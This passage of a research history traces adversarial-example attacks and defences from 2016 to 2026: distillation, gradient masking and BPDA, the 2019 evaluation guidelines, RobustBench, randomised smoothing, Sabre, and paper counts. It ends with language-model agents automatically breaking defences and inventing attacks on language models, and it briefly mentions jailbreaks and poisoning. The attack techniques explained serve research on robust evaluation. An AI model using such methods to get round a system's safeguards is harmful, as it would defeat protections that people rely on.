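The choice of f mattered even without a defence. They compared seven versions, and the worst was the loss that Szegedy and colleagues had used, which led to about three times as much distortion as the best. Near the original image, the gradient of the target label's probability is tiny, so c has to be huge for the search to start. Closer to success, the gradient is about half a million times larger, so the same c makes f far outweigh distance in the search. Using logits avoids this problem because they change almost linearly between the original and the altered image. This near-linearity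 also supports a looser version of the linear explanation, in which a path can cross many linear pieces and still be nearly straight.

| Attack on the MNIST classifier | Reported by | Success on ordinary network | Success on distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Papernot and colleagues | 95.89% | 0.45% |
| Fast gradient sign | Papernot and McDaniel | 88.03% | under 1.5% |
| Repaired saliency map | Carlini and Wagner | 86% | 96.4% |
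| Optimisation over logits | Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 100% |

The last attack also succeeded every time on CIFAR-10, and so did two versions that measured the change differently, one by the number of altered pixels and the other by the largest change to any pixel. The attacks had no limit on the size of the change, so the distance is a better measure of how much the defence helped. For a randomly chosen target label, distillation raised the average distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner called this slightly worse for the attacker, which understates the increase of about 80% on CIFAR-10. Even so, a distance of 0.60 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values changes each by less than three steps out of 255.

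Carlini and Wagner then broke the defence a second way, without access to the distilled network's gradients. They raised κ to produce adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, and with κ at 40 all of these also fooled the distilled network. Papernot and colleagues' substitute attack also got past distillation at every temperature they tried, and they classed the defence as gradient masking. Dividing the logits by the temperature made other attacks work but did not help the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not say why.

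### When the field began

Security researchers had made this mistake before, judging a classifier robust because an unsuitable attack had failed. Biggio and Roli recall that in 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a PDF malware detector with the most aggressive evasion they could think of. It worked on only 0.025% of malicious files, and they attributed the low success rate to the classifier's nonlinearity. But their attack was suited to linear classifiers. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues to show that such detectors were vulnerable.

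Biggio and Roli believe this history disproves the idea, which they found in a growing number of papers on security and computer vision, that the field began in 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues presented their discovery at a conference. They argue that deep learning researchers later rediscovered much of what earlier work had established. Their examples include using a smoother surrogate model to get around masked gradients, and attacks that take repeated gradient steps while staying within a limit.

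The dates support them, since the 2013 evasion paper, with its gradient attack and substitute detector, came out before Szegedy and colleagues posted theirs. The missing citations in the deep learning papers of 2013 and 2014 are also consistent with rediscovery, but they suggest that the two groups worked independently, and Biggio and Roli themselves speak of a "parallel discovery" from different premises. The charge of rediscovery fits the substitute attack less well, because Papernot and colleagues cited the 2013 evasion paper, added a way to generate new queries, and tested the attack on remotely hosted models of unknown type.

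There is a good case that Szegedy and colleagues had still found something new. Spam filters and malware detectors face opponents who rewrite whole messages or add dozens of keywords, and nobody expects such changes to be invisible. Szegedy and colleagues showed that an accurate image classifier could fail on pictures that looked unchanged to a person, and they found such a failure for every image they tested. In the 2013 evasion paper's experiment on digits, the changes were visible and the classifier was linear, although Biggio and Roli describe the experiment as the first such result on handwritten digits against nonlinear algorithms. Szegedy and colleagues also demonstrated transfer between networks with different designs and separate training data, while Biggio and Roli claim only to have shown it for the same algorithm trained on different data.

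The papers therefore support dating the study of attacks on machine learning earlier than the discovery that accurate vision models are unstable under imperceptible changes. Whether researchers are studying attacks or instability affects how they measure robustness. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that alters a label, which is a sensible way to study instability. Biggio and Roli object that a real attacker has no reason to stop there, and will use whatever changes the situation allows to make the model as confidently wrong as possible. Carlini and Wagner's attack partly covers both aims, since it searches for the nearest adversarial example when κ is zero and accepts a larger change for a more confident mistake when κ is higher.

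## Counting the papers, 2016 to 2026

In a footnote to their 2017 paper disputing the field's starting date, Biggio and Roli wrote that more than 150 papers on the subject had appeared in two years on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal or conference. That is about six a month, compared with about seven a day in August 2026.

### What the lists show

Most of the dated totals come from Nicholas Carlini's list of all the adversarial example papers he could find on arXiv. Carlini, who had broken defensive distillation with David Wagner, linked to the list from a page of recommended reading (Carlini 2018) and put it at more than 1,000 papers when he last updated that page in November 2019. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson 2021), a talk by a Microsoft researcher at a USENIX event, counted more than 2,300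 papers in the previous six years. Carlini's list stopped in September 2025 with 13,697 entries. Waseda University announced an automatic continuation in *New pages* and had found 2,806 more papers by 1 September 2026.

| Date of the count | Papers | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | over 150 | the previous two years | Biggio and Roli |
| November 2019 | over 1,000 | all years | Carlini |
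| February 2021 | over 2,300 | the previous six years | Anderson |
| September 2025 | 13,697 | all years | Carlini's list, as reported by Waseda University |
| 1 September 2026 | 2,806 | since 15 September 2025 | Waseda University |

Between November 2019 and September 2025, a span of 5.8 years, the list grew by a factor of 13.7. If the growth was exponential, the doubling time was

5.8 × ln 2 / ln(13,697 / 1,000) ≈ 1.5 years.

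The starting figure is imprecise because "1000+" could mean well over 1,000. If the list had reached 1,500 by then, the doubling time would be 1.8 years.

Growth has since fallen well below that rate. A list that doubled every year and a half would have gained about 7,400 papers in the 11.5 months after Carlini stopped. Waseda found 2,806, or about 244 a month. At that pace, the 13,697 entries would take nearly five years to double.

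Monthly output may have stopped rising. Waseda lists 341 papers for May 2026, 295 for June, 220 for July and 226 for August. That leaves 1,724 for the seven and a half months before May, or about 230 a month. July and August were slightly below that average. The peak in May and June probably has to do with conference deadlines, since NeurIPS takes submissions in May.

Comparing 244 papers a month with the years before is harder. Carlini's list gained about 182 a month on average between 2019 and 2025, but output was rising, so the average understates the rate at the end of that period. If output started at 80 papers a month and rose steadily, it would have had to reach about 285 by September 2025 to produce that average. On that assumption, the field was publishing more just before the list stopped than it has since.

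### What counts as a paper on the subject

The apparent slowdown starts just when the counting method changed. Carlini's list covers papers that are mainly about adversarial examples or use them extensively. Applying that rule takes judgement, as Peter Lorenz found when he built a similar list. His *Adversrial Examples (Related Work)* describes a program that automatically adds new papers, each with a probability based on the words it contains. About twice a week, Lorenz goes through them and removes the ones that don't belong. He admits that he may have missed papers and made some inconsistent decisions.

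Waseda's continuation also uses a program that scores papers by the words in them. It gives each word a weight that rises with its frequency in a paper and falls with its frequency across all papers, a scheme called TF-IDF. A logistic regression trained on Carlini's 13,697 entries turns these weights into a probability that the paper belongs on the list. On test data, a random paper from the list scored higher than a random paper from outside it 99.8% of the time.

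The ranking is excellent, but the count also depends on the cut-off. Waseda includes every paper that the program gives at least a 40% chance of belonging, so some of the papers counted are, by the program's own estimate, more likely not to belong. A cut-off of 50% would have reduced the August 2026 count from 226 papers to 171, and a cut-off of 90% would have reduced it to 40.

The titles cover a wide range of topics. Alongside attacks on image classifiers are many papers on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to break its own rules, and on poisoning, where the attacker tampers with training data. Some of the poisoning papers score above 90%. The count also includes some papers by mistake, such as one on overloading web servers and another on catching cheats in online games.

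A loose cut-off inflates the total, and it can also distort the trend if the mix of papers changes. The mix has changed because research on language models has brought in new subjects and vocabulary. A count limited to altered images would probably show a flatter curve in recent years than a count of every attack on a model.

Carlini has also counted the literature another way. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, wanted a large collection of defences on which to test whether language models could break them. They started with 612,495 arXiv papers from ten years and narrowed them down in stages:

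- A simple word-based classifier left just over 10,000 papers that might concern adversarial examples.
- The language model GPT-4o picked out 1,652 that might propose a defence.
- After discarding papers without a link to code, they selected by hand 211 that were certainly defences and differed enough from one another.
- They got the code of 46 papers to run.

The 10,000 fits reasonably well with the 13,697 on Carlini's list six months later, but both counts are word-based and involve the same researcher, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The later stages show more about what the growth consisted of. Dozens of variants of adversarial training differed only in ways that didn't matter to an attacker, so Carlini and his co-authors kept only one or a few. Most of the code that failed did so for ordinary reasons, such as outdated libraries and missing instructions.

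Counts from other databases differ far more. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* reports 973 records from a search for "Adversarial Attacks on Artificial Intelligence" in the Web of Science, an index of scholarly publications. The Research Almanac of the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project, counts 8,984 English-language articles on adversarial machine learning by authors in China from 2019 to 2024, and gives their share of the world total as 27%. That implies a world total of about 33,000 articles, or some 460 a month. The total is more than thirty times the Web of Science figure, and the monthly rate is about two and a half times the average rate at which Carlini's list grew.

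### Growth compared with other research

Much of the increase would have happened even if adversarial examples had kept a constant share of research. *LEGOBench* (2024) shows that monthly arXiv submissions grew exponentially from 1995 to 2022. The 10,000 papers in *AutoAdvExBench* were about 1.6% of those searched, but one percentage for the whole decade doesn't show whether that share rose.

ETO's figures allow a better comparison because they cover other subjects over the same period. The table shows how much annual output changed between 2019 and 2024. The cybersecurity figures also come from ETO.

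| Authors in | Adversarial machine learning | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| India | +395% | +87% |
| China | +105% | +40% |
| United States | −9% | +1% |

In China and India, adversarial machine learning grew much faster than security research in general. It shrank slightly in the United States and by 13% in Germany. American articles still get more citations, averaging 43 against 26 for Chinese articles and 12 for Indian ones. US authors account for 18% of all articles but 26% of the most cited group.

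The growth looks modest next to the rest of AI. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that research on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles, grew by 268% in China and 28% in the United States over the same years. Worldwide, research on large language models grew by 886%. Adversarial machine learning gained ground within security in China and India, but in both China and the United States it grew more slowly than at least one large related area of AI.

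### Which field publishes the papers

None of these totals separates security researchers from machine learning researchers, but a few bibliometric studies (statistical analyses of publications) do so by venue. Zhang, whose count of attacks and defences came up earlier, labelled papers by hand, using the title and the citing review's description, then the abstract if there was still doubt. The result was 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers. Of these, 629 had appeared at AI venues and 279 at security venues. So even reviews written for a security audience drew on more than twice as many papers from AI venues as from security venues.

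Zhang's yearly counts of attack and defence papers were close until about 2015, diverged in 2016, and were furthest apart in 2021. Both counts then fell, but Zhang attributes this to the delay before new work appears in reviews, so the fall doesn't show whether the field has slowed.

Counts made directly at the conferences show a sharper division of labour. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) found more than 400 papers over three years at six leading computer vision and machine learning venues. About 74% of those at the machine learning venues were about defences, compared with 40% at the vision venues. In Zhang's data, defences make up only 51% to 55% of the papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The most likely reason is that security reviewers cite the attacks from those conferences but omit many of the defences.

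A smaller collection supports the same conclusion. *Landseer* (2026) gathered 54 works on defending models, of which 28 came from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR and seven from the four main security conferences. Another team might have selected different works, though.

The balance also depends on the kind of data under attack. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 papers on attacks against models that work on tables of data, such as financial records. Security venues and AI venues had published 14 each. The 53 papers were spread over 46 venues, so researchers working on this problem had hardly any regular meeting place. Output rose from 2018 to 2021 and then levelled off.

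There is less evidence about authors. Paracha and Arshad (2024), in *A bibliometric study toward quantitative research assessment of security of machine learning*, analysed publications from 2000 to 2023 in Scopus, another large index. Battista Biggio had the most collaborators, with 143 co-authors. That fits his place in the earlier meetings, but the count does not show how many of them came from the other field. The study's growth figure is hard to use because it compares two overlapping periods, 2021–2022 and 2020–2022. More than 90% of the publications it found were in journals, which suggests that its sample missed much of the work, since both fields publish mainly at conferences.

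### Why the literature grew so fast

Public data is the most obvious explanation. Image classification supplied something close to the benchmark that the Dagstuhl participants had wanted in 2012. Anybody could download MNIST or CIFAR-10, choose a limit on the size of the change, run an attack and report a percentage. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* found that most papers at machine learning venues also used vision models for their experiments. For tabular data, a systematic review found only 53 papers. Easy public benchmarks could explain this difference, but researchers may also have simply followed deep learning, whose most famous successes at the time were with images.

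The experiments were also cheap. A university group could train a digit classifier and run Goodfellow's fast attack on it without special equipment. ETO's figures on institutions are consistent with low costs. The Chinese Academy of Sciences produced 545 articles between 2019 and 2024, while Microsoft, the most prolific company, produced 140. If the work had required industrial computing power, companies would probably have had a larger share. Zhang similarly argues that attacks outnumber defences because a university researcher can demonstrate that a system fails, but protecting one in daily use often takes engineering that only its owner can do.

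Free software reduced the effort further. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) recommends three packages, CleverHans, Foolbox and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which let a researcher run standard attacks without programming them from scratch. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) cites versions of CleverHans and Foolbox from 2017, shortly before the number of papers began to rise quickly. The timing is consistent with the packages causing this growth, but they were also a response to demand, because people write software for a subject that others are already taking up. Shared code still did not make it easy to build on earlier defences, since Carlini and his co-authors got only 46 of their 211 to run.

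Outsiders could also enter a contest in which teams submitted attacks and defences to be run against each other. The organisers published their account of it in 2018, between the count of 150 papers and the count of 1,000. The contest may have drawn people into the field, but no study has compared the later output of entrants with that of similar researchers who did not enter.

These advantages may explain how so many people could join the field, but they were available in every country, so they explain the differences between countries poorly. American researchers had the same datasets and packages in 2024 as in 2019, and more computing power, yet they published less on the subject. Research as a whole grew in China and India, which must account for part of the difference, though their output on adversarial machine learning also grew faster than their output on security.

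Researchers also had two incentives to write about the subject. First, the papers attracted attention. ETO's *Key trends in global cybersecurity research* notes that many of the ten most cited cybersecurity articles of 2017 to 2022 were about machine learning, some of them about attacks on it. Second, each new kind of model gives attackers a new target, and Zhang argues that showing one new failure is often enough for a paper, while a defence has to hold up against attackers who adapt to it. The new targets in the Waseda list for the summer of 2026 include robots that follow spoken or written instructions, the long-term memory of AI agents, and the files of instructions, called skills, that people install to teach agents new tasks.

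## Broken defences and the rules for testing them, 2017 to 2025

After breaking defensive distillation, Carlini and Wagner turned to methods that try to detect and reject adversarial examples. In 2017 they presented attacks at AISec that got past ten such methods. Few researchers had tested their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence using knowledge of how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) put the share of defences that had faced one by 2017 at close to zero. Over the next few years, a small group of people made adaptive attacks the expected test at machine learning conferences.

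### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The defence that has held up best also dates from 2017. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began by writing down what a robust model should achieve. The five researchers, all at MIT, wanted the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where S is the set of changes the attacker may make and L is the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's, which is to keep even the worst-case loss low. Goodfellow's adversarial training fits the formula as a rough solution, because a single fast gradient step is a crude guess at the maximum.

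Mądry and colleagues replaced that guess with a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the permitted distance of the image and takes several smaller fast gradient steps. After each step, it moves any value that has passed the limit back to it, much as the 2013 evasion attack did.

Training then updates the network on the attacked images instead of the originals. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the limit was 8 out of 255 and the attack took seven steps of size 2. Each step needs a separate forward and backward pass through the network, so this training takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

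The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. It got 56.1% right under the fast gradient sign method and 45.8% under a 20-step version of PGD. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". On MNIST digits, accuracy reached 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, with changes of up to 0.3.

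Training had to use a strong attack. Networks trained against the fast gradient sign method at these limits resisted that attack but had no robustness to PGD. Size also mattered, since a small network trained against PGD assigned every image the same label.

PGD has not been proven to find the true maximum, and a network's loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues therefore ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but almost equally high. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, and compared this to cryptography, where a system only has to withstand opponents with limited computing power. They also published their code and invited others to attack their models.

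### Seven of nine defences at ICLR 2018

ICLR accepted the paper and several other defences for its 2018 conference. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine accepted defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They excluded two papers that offered proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness.

Seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker. The other two both used adversarial training. Athalye's team could not reduce the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 model below 47%, and noted that Mądry's team had already run all the checks for masking that Athalye's paper recommended. The claimed accuracy of the other defence was only about 16%, against changes half as large.

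They found three causes of masking, and each called for a different attack:

- Some defences included a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. The attack substitutes an approximation for that step when it calculates the gradient.
- Others made random changes to the image or the network, so a single gradient was mostly noise. The attack averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Two defences ran a long computation to clean up each image, and gradients passing back through it shrank to nothing or exploded. The attack either approximates the computation or searches over a different set of variables.

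### A small example of gradient masking

The linear classifier from the beginning of this report shows how the approximation works. It has 3,072 inputs between 0 and 1, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker who moves every input by 8/255 can shift its score by 0.96. If the defender rounds each input to the nearest tenth before passing it to the classifier, 0.62 and 0.621 both become 0.6. A tiny change to an input then almost never changes the score, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it leaves the inputs unchanged.

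The attacker can pretend, for the gradient only, that the rounding step returns its input unchanged. The gradient is then just the list of weights, and the attacker moves each input by 8/255 in the direction of its weight, as before. Most inputs still round to the same tenth. But if their values are evenly spread, about 31% lie close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it, and each of these jumps by a full 0.1. The score shifts by

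3,072 × 0.314 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96,

which is the same as without the defence. The rounding hid the direction of the attack and did nothing to reduce its effect.

Athalye and colleagues called this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If g is the awkward step and f is the rest of the network, the attacker computes the real f(g(x)) on the forward pass and uses the gradient of f at g(x) on the backward pass. If g alters the image too much for this to work, the attacker finds a smooth function close to g and uses its gradient in place of g's. The attacker must use this approximation only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it on the forward pass, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

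One defence they broke this way was thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors, who included Goodfellow, combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes limited to about 8/255. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to withstand a stronger one.

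In the original paper, adversarial examples made on a different model had cut the accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which had full access to the network, had left it at 80%. An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can, so the white-box attack must have been faulty. Athalye and colleagues listed other signs of a faulty attack, such as when one large step works better than many small ones, when random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, or when an attacker with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.

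The study included every paper that met its criteria, so seven out of nine is a real failure rate for one conference. The figure is slightly harsh, because the inventors of one of the seven said they had never intended it as a defence. The study appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, which was now publishing attacks as research in their own right.

### The 2019 guidelines

A year later, researchers from both fields wrote down how to test a defence in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The nine authors came from Google, MIT and the University of Tübingen. They included Carlini and Papernot, whose distillation defence Carlini had broken, as well as Goodfellow and Mądry from machine learning. They published it as a living document that anybody could help revise.

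Carlini and colleagues described robustness as a negative goal, because a defence works only if no permitted attack succeeds. After months building a defence, its inventors therefore have to change their mindset and try as hard as they can to break it. In their guidelines, Carlini and colleagues rejected testing against an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in their 2017 study of detection methods only to show how weak some of the methods were, and they now regretted that others cited the study to justify such tests.

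Much of the document is a checklist. Its main demands are a precise threat model, an adaptive attack on the complete defence, and the release of code and trained models. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them. Other items help to catch an attack that isn't working properly:

- Doubling the number of steps should not make the attack more successful. If it does, the original attack stopped too early.
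- Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing when the permitted change is large. An attacker who can move every pixel by half its range can turn any picture a uniform grey.
- Attacks that don't use gradients should do worse than attacks that do.
- Researchers should count an image as broken if any of their attacks succeeds on it, instead of reporting each attack's average separately.

The rules bind attackers too. An attack counts as a break only if it stays within the threat model that the defence stated.

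Carlini and colleagues warned readers not to follow the list blindly. They thought that some useless defences would probably satisfy every item, and noted that Mądry's defence, one of the strongest known, did not satisfy them all. This makes the guidelines awkward for reviewers new to the subject, who can easily apply a checklist but lack the experience needed for the judgement it is supposed to support.

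### Thirteen more defences fall

By 2020 most researchers had accepted that defences should be tested against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that a third of defences were tested this way in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and broke them all. Carlini (2020) wrote in a blog post about the study, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, that ten of the thirteen papers had tried an adaptive attack.

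A defence called k-Winners-Take-All shows how an honest attempt could fail. In each layer of the network, it keeps the largest values and sets the others to zero. Its inventors designed it so that even a tiny change to the image alters which values survive, making the network's output jump and the gradient useless. They also tested it against adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network, believing this to be the strongest kind of black-box attack, and reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the defence was combined with adversarial training.

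Tramèr and colleagues thought such transfer attacks were often weak. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps and revealed the general slope. After 100 steps guided by these averages, accuracy was 0.16%.

Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to an image and checking how much the scores changed. It easily caught standard attacks because their images were either very close to the boundary between two labels, and so sensitive to noise, or classified with unusual confidence. Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary image with a different label and altered the attacked image until its scores matched, so the detector classed it as normal. A refined version of the attack fooled the classifier and evaded the detector every time.

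Breaking the defences required no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the problem was how researchers tested their defences, and that many had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without adapting it to their own defence. Twelve of the thirteen teams that had built the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they selected, but they chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen is not a failure rate like the one for ICLR 2018. It does show that three leading conferences were still accepting defences with serious flaws after the guidelines came out, and that an adaptive attack in a paper was weak evidence of robustness unless the reader could judge how good the attack was.

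### Why reviewers kept accepting them

Carlini had expected defences to be clearly improving. He was most worried that they were still failing in the same ways, often in papers with long arguments that the gradients were fine. He gave three reasons.

Testing a defence is hard, particularly for machine learning researchers, who are not used to thinking like an attacker. Conferences also had too few qualified reviewers. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each recently received 50 to 100 submissions proposing defences, so a few were bound to reach reviewers who could not spot a bad evaluation. Finally, researchers had nothing to gain from breaking their own work, because someone who spends six months on a defence and then defeats it has a negative result, which conferences rarely publish.

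Carlini added that reviewers seemed to want high accuracy against every kind of attacker. They turned down papers that made modest claims about a restricted threat model, though he thought such papers were more likely to be correct. Reviewers were treating robustness as a score to maximise, which rewarded testing defences against weak attacks.

### Leaderboards

Machine learning researchers also responded in their own way, by building a better benchmark. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, and ran the tests themselves instead of relying on the models' inventors. An earlier website had depended on volunteers to attack the listed defences, and too few had done so.

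RobustBench uses a set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, and the fourth queries the model without using gradients. Each attack runs on the images that the previous ones failed to break. The attacks need no tuning, so an inexperienced or hopeful researcher has little chance to weaken the test. For almost every model, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported.

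To get this reliability, Croce and colleagues had to exclude models with zero gradients, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation loop on each image. These traits are close to the three causes of masking that Athalye and colleagues had found, and Croce and colleagues knew of no standard test that worked on models with them. They also acknowledged that researchers might adapt new defences to AutoAttack, so they invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks and added a warning flag for suspicious results.

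Any score on the leaderboard is an upper bound on robustness, since a better attack could lower it. The scores also measure robustness only to small norm-bounded changes. Within those limits, they were difficult to inflate.

### Certified defences and randomised smoothing

A certified defence proves that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, which removes the need to search for a stronger one within that limit. The best-known example is randomised smoothing. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) credits Lecuyer and colleagues with popularising it. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how strong its guarantee can be.

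The method works with any classifier f. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label:

g(x) = the label c with the highest P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise ε is Gaussian, and σ is its standard deviation. If an attacker changes the image slightly, most of the noisy copies are ones that could easily have come from the original, so the vote cannot shift by much. Suppose the winning label gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half. No change shorter than

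R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ at 0.5 and 84% of the vote, R is about 0.5. Even 99% of the vote raises it only to about 1.2. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise, so the vote becomes less decisive.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs as both correctly labelled and safe from any change shorter than 0.5. At the time, no other certified defence had worked on images as large as ImageNet's. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. A limit of 0.5 allows an attacker to change one colour value by half its range, or all 150,528 values in a photograph 224 pixels square by only a third of one step each on the 0-to-255 scale.

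According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the method typically certifies a distance smaller than changes people cannot see, and it requires substantial computation. A program can only estimate p by sampling, so, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains, the certificate holds with high probability, not with certainty.

A further objection in the 2019 guidelines is that a proof of robustness, unlike a proof about a cryptographic algorithm, covers only particular images. Smoothing can produce a certificate for each new image, but this guarantees only that the label will stay the same, not that it is correct. Carlini and colleagues still preferred proofs in principle, although they estimated that the best unproven defences were often orders of magnitude more robust.

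### Sabre and the security conferences

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted a defence called Sabre for 2024. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, broke it by changing one line of its code. Its acceptance at a security conference suggests that the problem was not just inexperienced reviewers at machine learning conferences.

Sabre filters an image before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. Its paper reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time at a limit of 8/255, and that accuracy was about 93% when the attacker could move every pixel by half its range, enough to turn every picture grey. On one set of speech recordings, Sabre was right 84% of the time without an attack and 96% under one. When Carlini gave the language model GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the paper, GPT-4 identified both problems.

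The cause was a misuse of BPDA. Sabre's test code replaced the filter's gradient with an approximation, as an attacker would for a step with no useful gradient. But the filter already had a good gradient, so the approximation weakened the attack. When Carlini removed the approximation, accuracy at 8/255 fell to 0%.

The Sabre team accepted this result and revised the code three times, and Carlini broke each revision with another tiny change. One version rounded its inputs using a function whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. On the last version, PGD raised the accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of its steps and accuracy fell to 4%. The team did not confirm that final attack.

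Their reply shows that the two sides understood "adaptive attack" differently. Sabre's authors meant an attack that picks the best of several existing methods for each image, and they considered attacks designed specifically against Sabre to be outside the scope of their paper. AutoAttack, which they had used, fits their definition. But its creators had described it as a complement to adaptive attacks, and Sabre's authors never told readers in the paper that they were using the term in another sense. The paper appeared at a security conference, but it used a machine learning tool in place of the security field's own test.

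The same conference had accepted defensive distillation in 2016 and another defence with a flawed evaluation in 2023. Three papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and security conferences may still do better on average, but these cases suggest that security reviewers do not reliably catch such errors. A reviewer who knows Kerckhoffs' principle may have no experience debugging gradients, and few people had both kinds of knowledge. Carlini took part in the 2018 and 2020 studies, the guidelines and the attack on Sabre.

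### Image scores up to 2026

Scores for adversarially trained image models have improved considerably since 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 models from RobustBench, 98 of them on its main CIFAR-10 ranking. The table shows the best results on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
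| Top of RobustBench, 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Most robust in Bunzel's 2026 analysis | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The first row uses 20 steps of PGD and the others use AutoAttack, in one case with an extra attack, so the real improvement since 2017 is probably somewhat larger. Some of it came from additional training data, which the 2021 leader used. An attacker can still cause an error on a quarter of these small photographs by changing pixel values by eight steps out of 255. None of the 98 models dates from after 2024, which may mean researchers had moved on to other problems.

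Bunzel mainly examines how much accuracy classifiers lose when they are made robust. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of CIFAR-10 right, about six percentage points more than the most robust one. The 98 models were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Bunzel had to use a similar design for about half of the 186 models, but leaving those out of the CIFAR-10 comparison changed the average very little. Papers on robust models rarely report this loss. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* adds that adversarial training scales poorly to large models and gives little protection against kinds of change that the training did not include.

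### Automating the attacks

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues stressed that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Five years later, Tramèr, Carlini and three others used *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how far language models could automate them. They took 51 defences from the 46 papers whose code they got to run, and added 24 from a self-study course, which were real defences rewritten to be easy to analyse. A model succeeds if it cuts a defence's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

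Carlini and colleagues split the job into four steps that a human attacker would follow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model on real code in the first version of the study, and the table shows for how many of the 51 defences it completed each step.

| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence as a function from image to label scores | 31 |
| Make that function differentiable | 22 |
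| Fool it with a single gradient step | 13 |
| Fool it with many steps | 11 |

Old and untidy code caused many of the failures. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions missing from that version. Gradient masking caused other failures. When a gradient existed but did not help the attack, the models never managed to repair it.

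Carlini and colleagues presented the final version at ICML in July 2025, with better results. Several agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Researchers had already published attacks that broke some of the defences, and the models may have seen those papers in training, but giving a model the relevant attack paper had hardly helped it in the earlier tests. Breaking one of the real defences also did not necessarily refute the paper that proposed it, because Carlini and colleagues sometimes ran a simplified version of a defence or used settings that were not the best.

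*Claudini* (2026) reports that agents were soon also inventing attacks. With no human involved in the search, they devised algorithms for attacking language models, and these beat more than 30 existing methods. This makes the 2020 claim about automation seem outdated, and it could ease the shortage of reviewers. In the first *AutoAdvExBench* study, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees, so a conference could afford to run an agent on every defence it receives. Reviewers would have a clear reason to reject a paper's claim if the attack succeeded, but they could conclude little from a failure, because an old software library might have stopped the agent.

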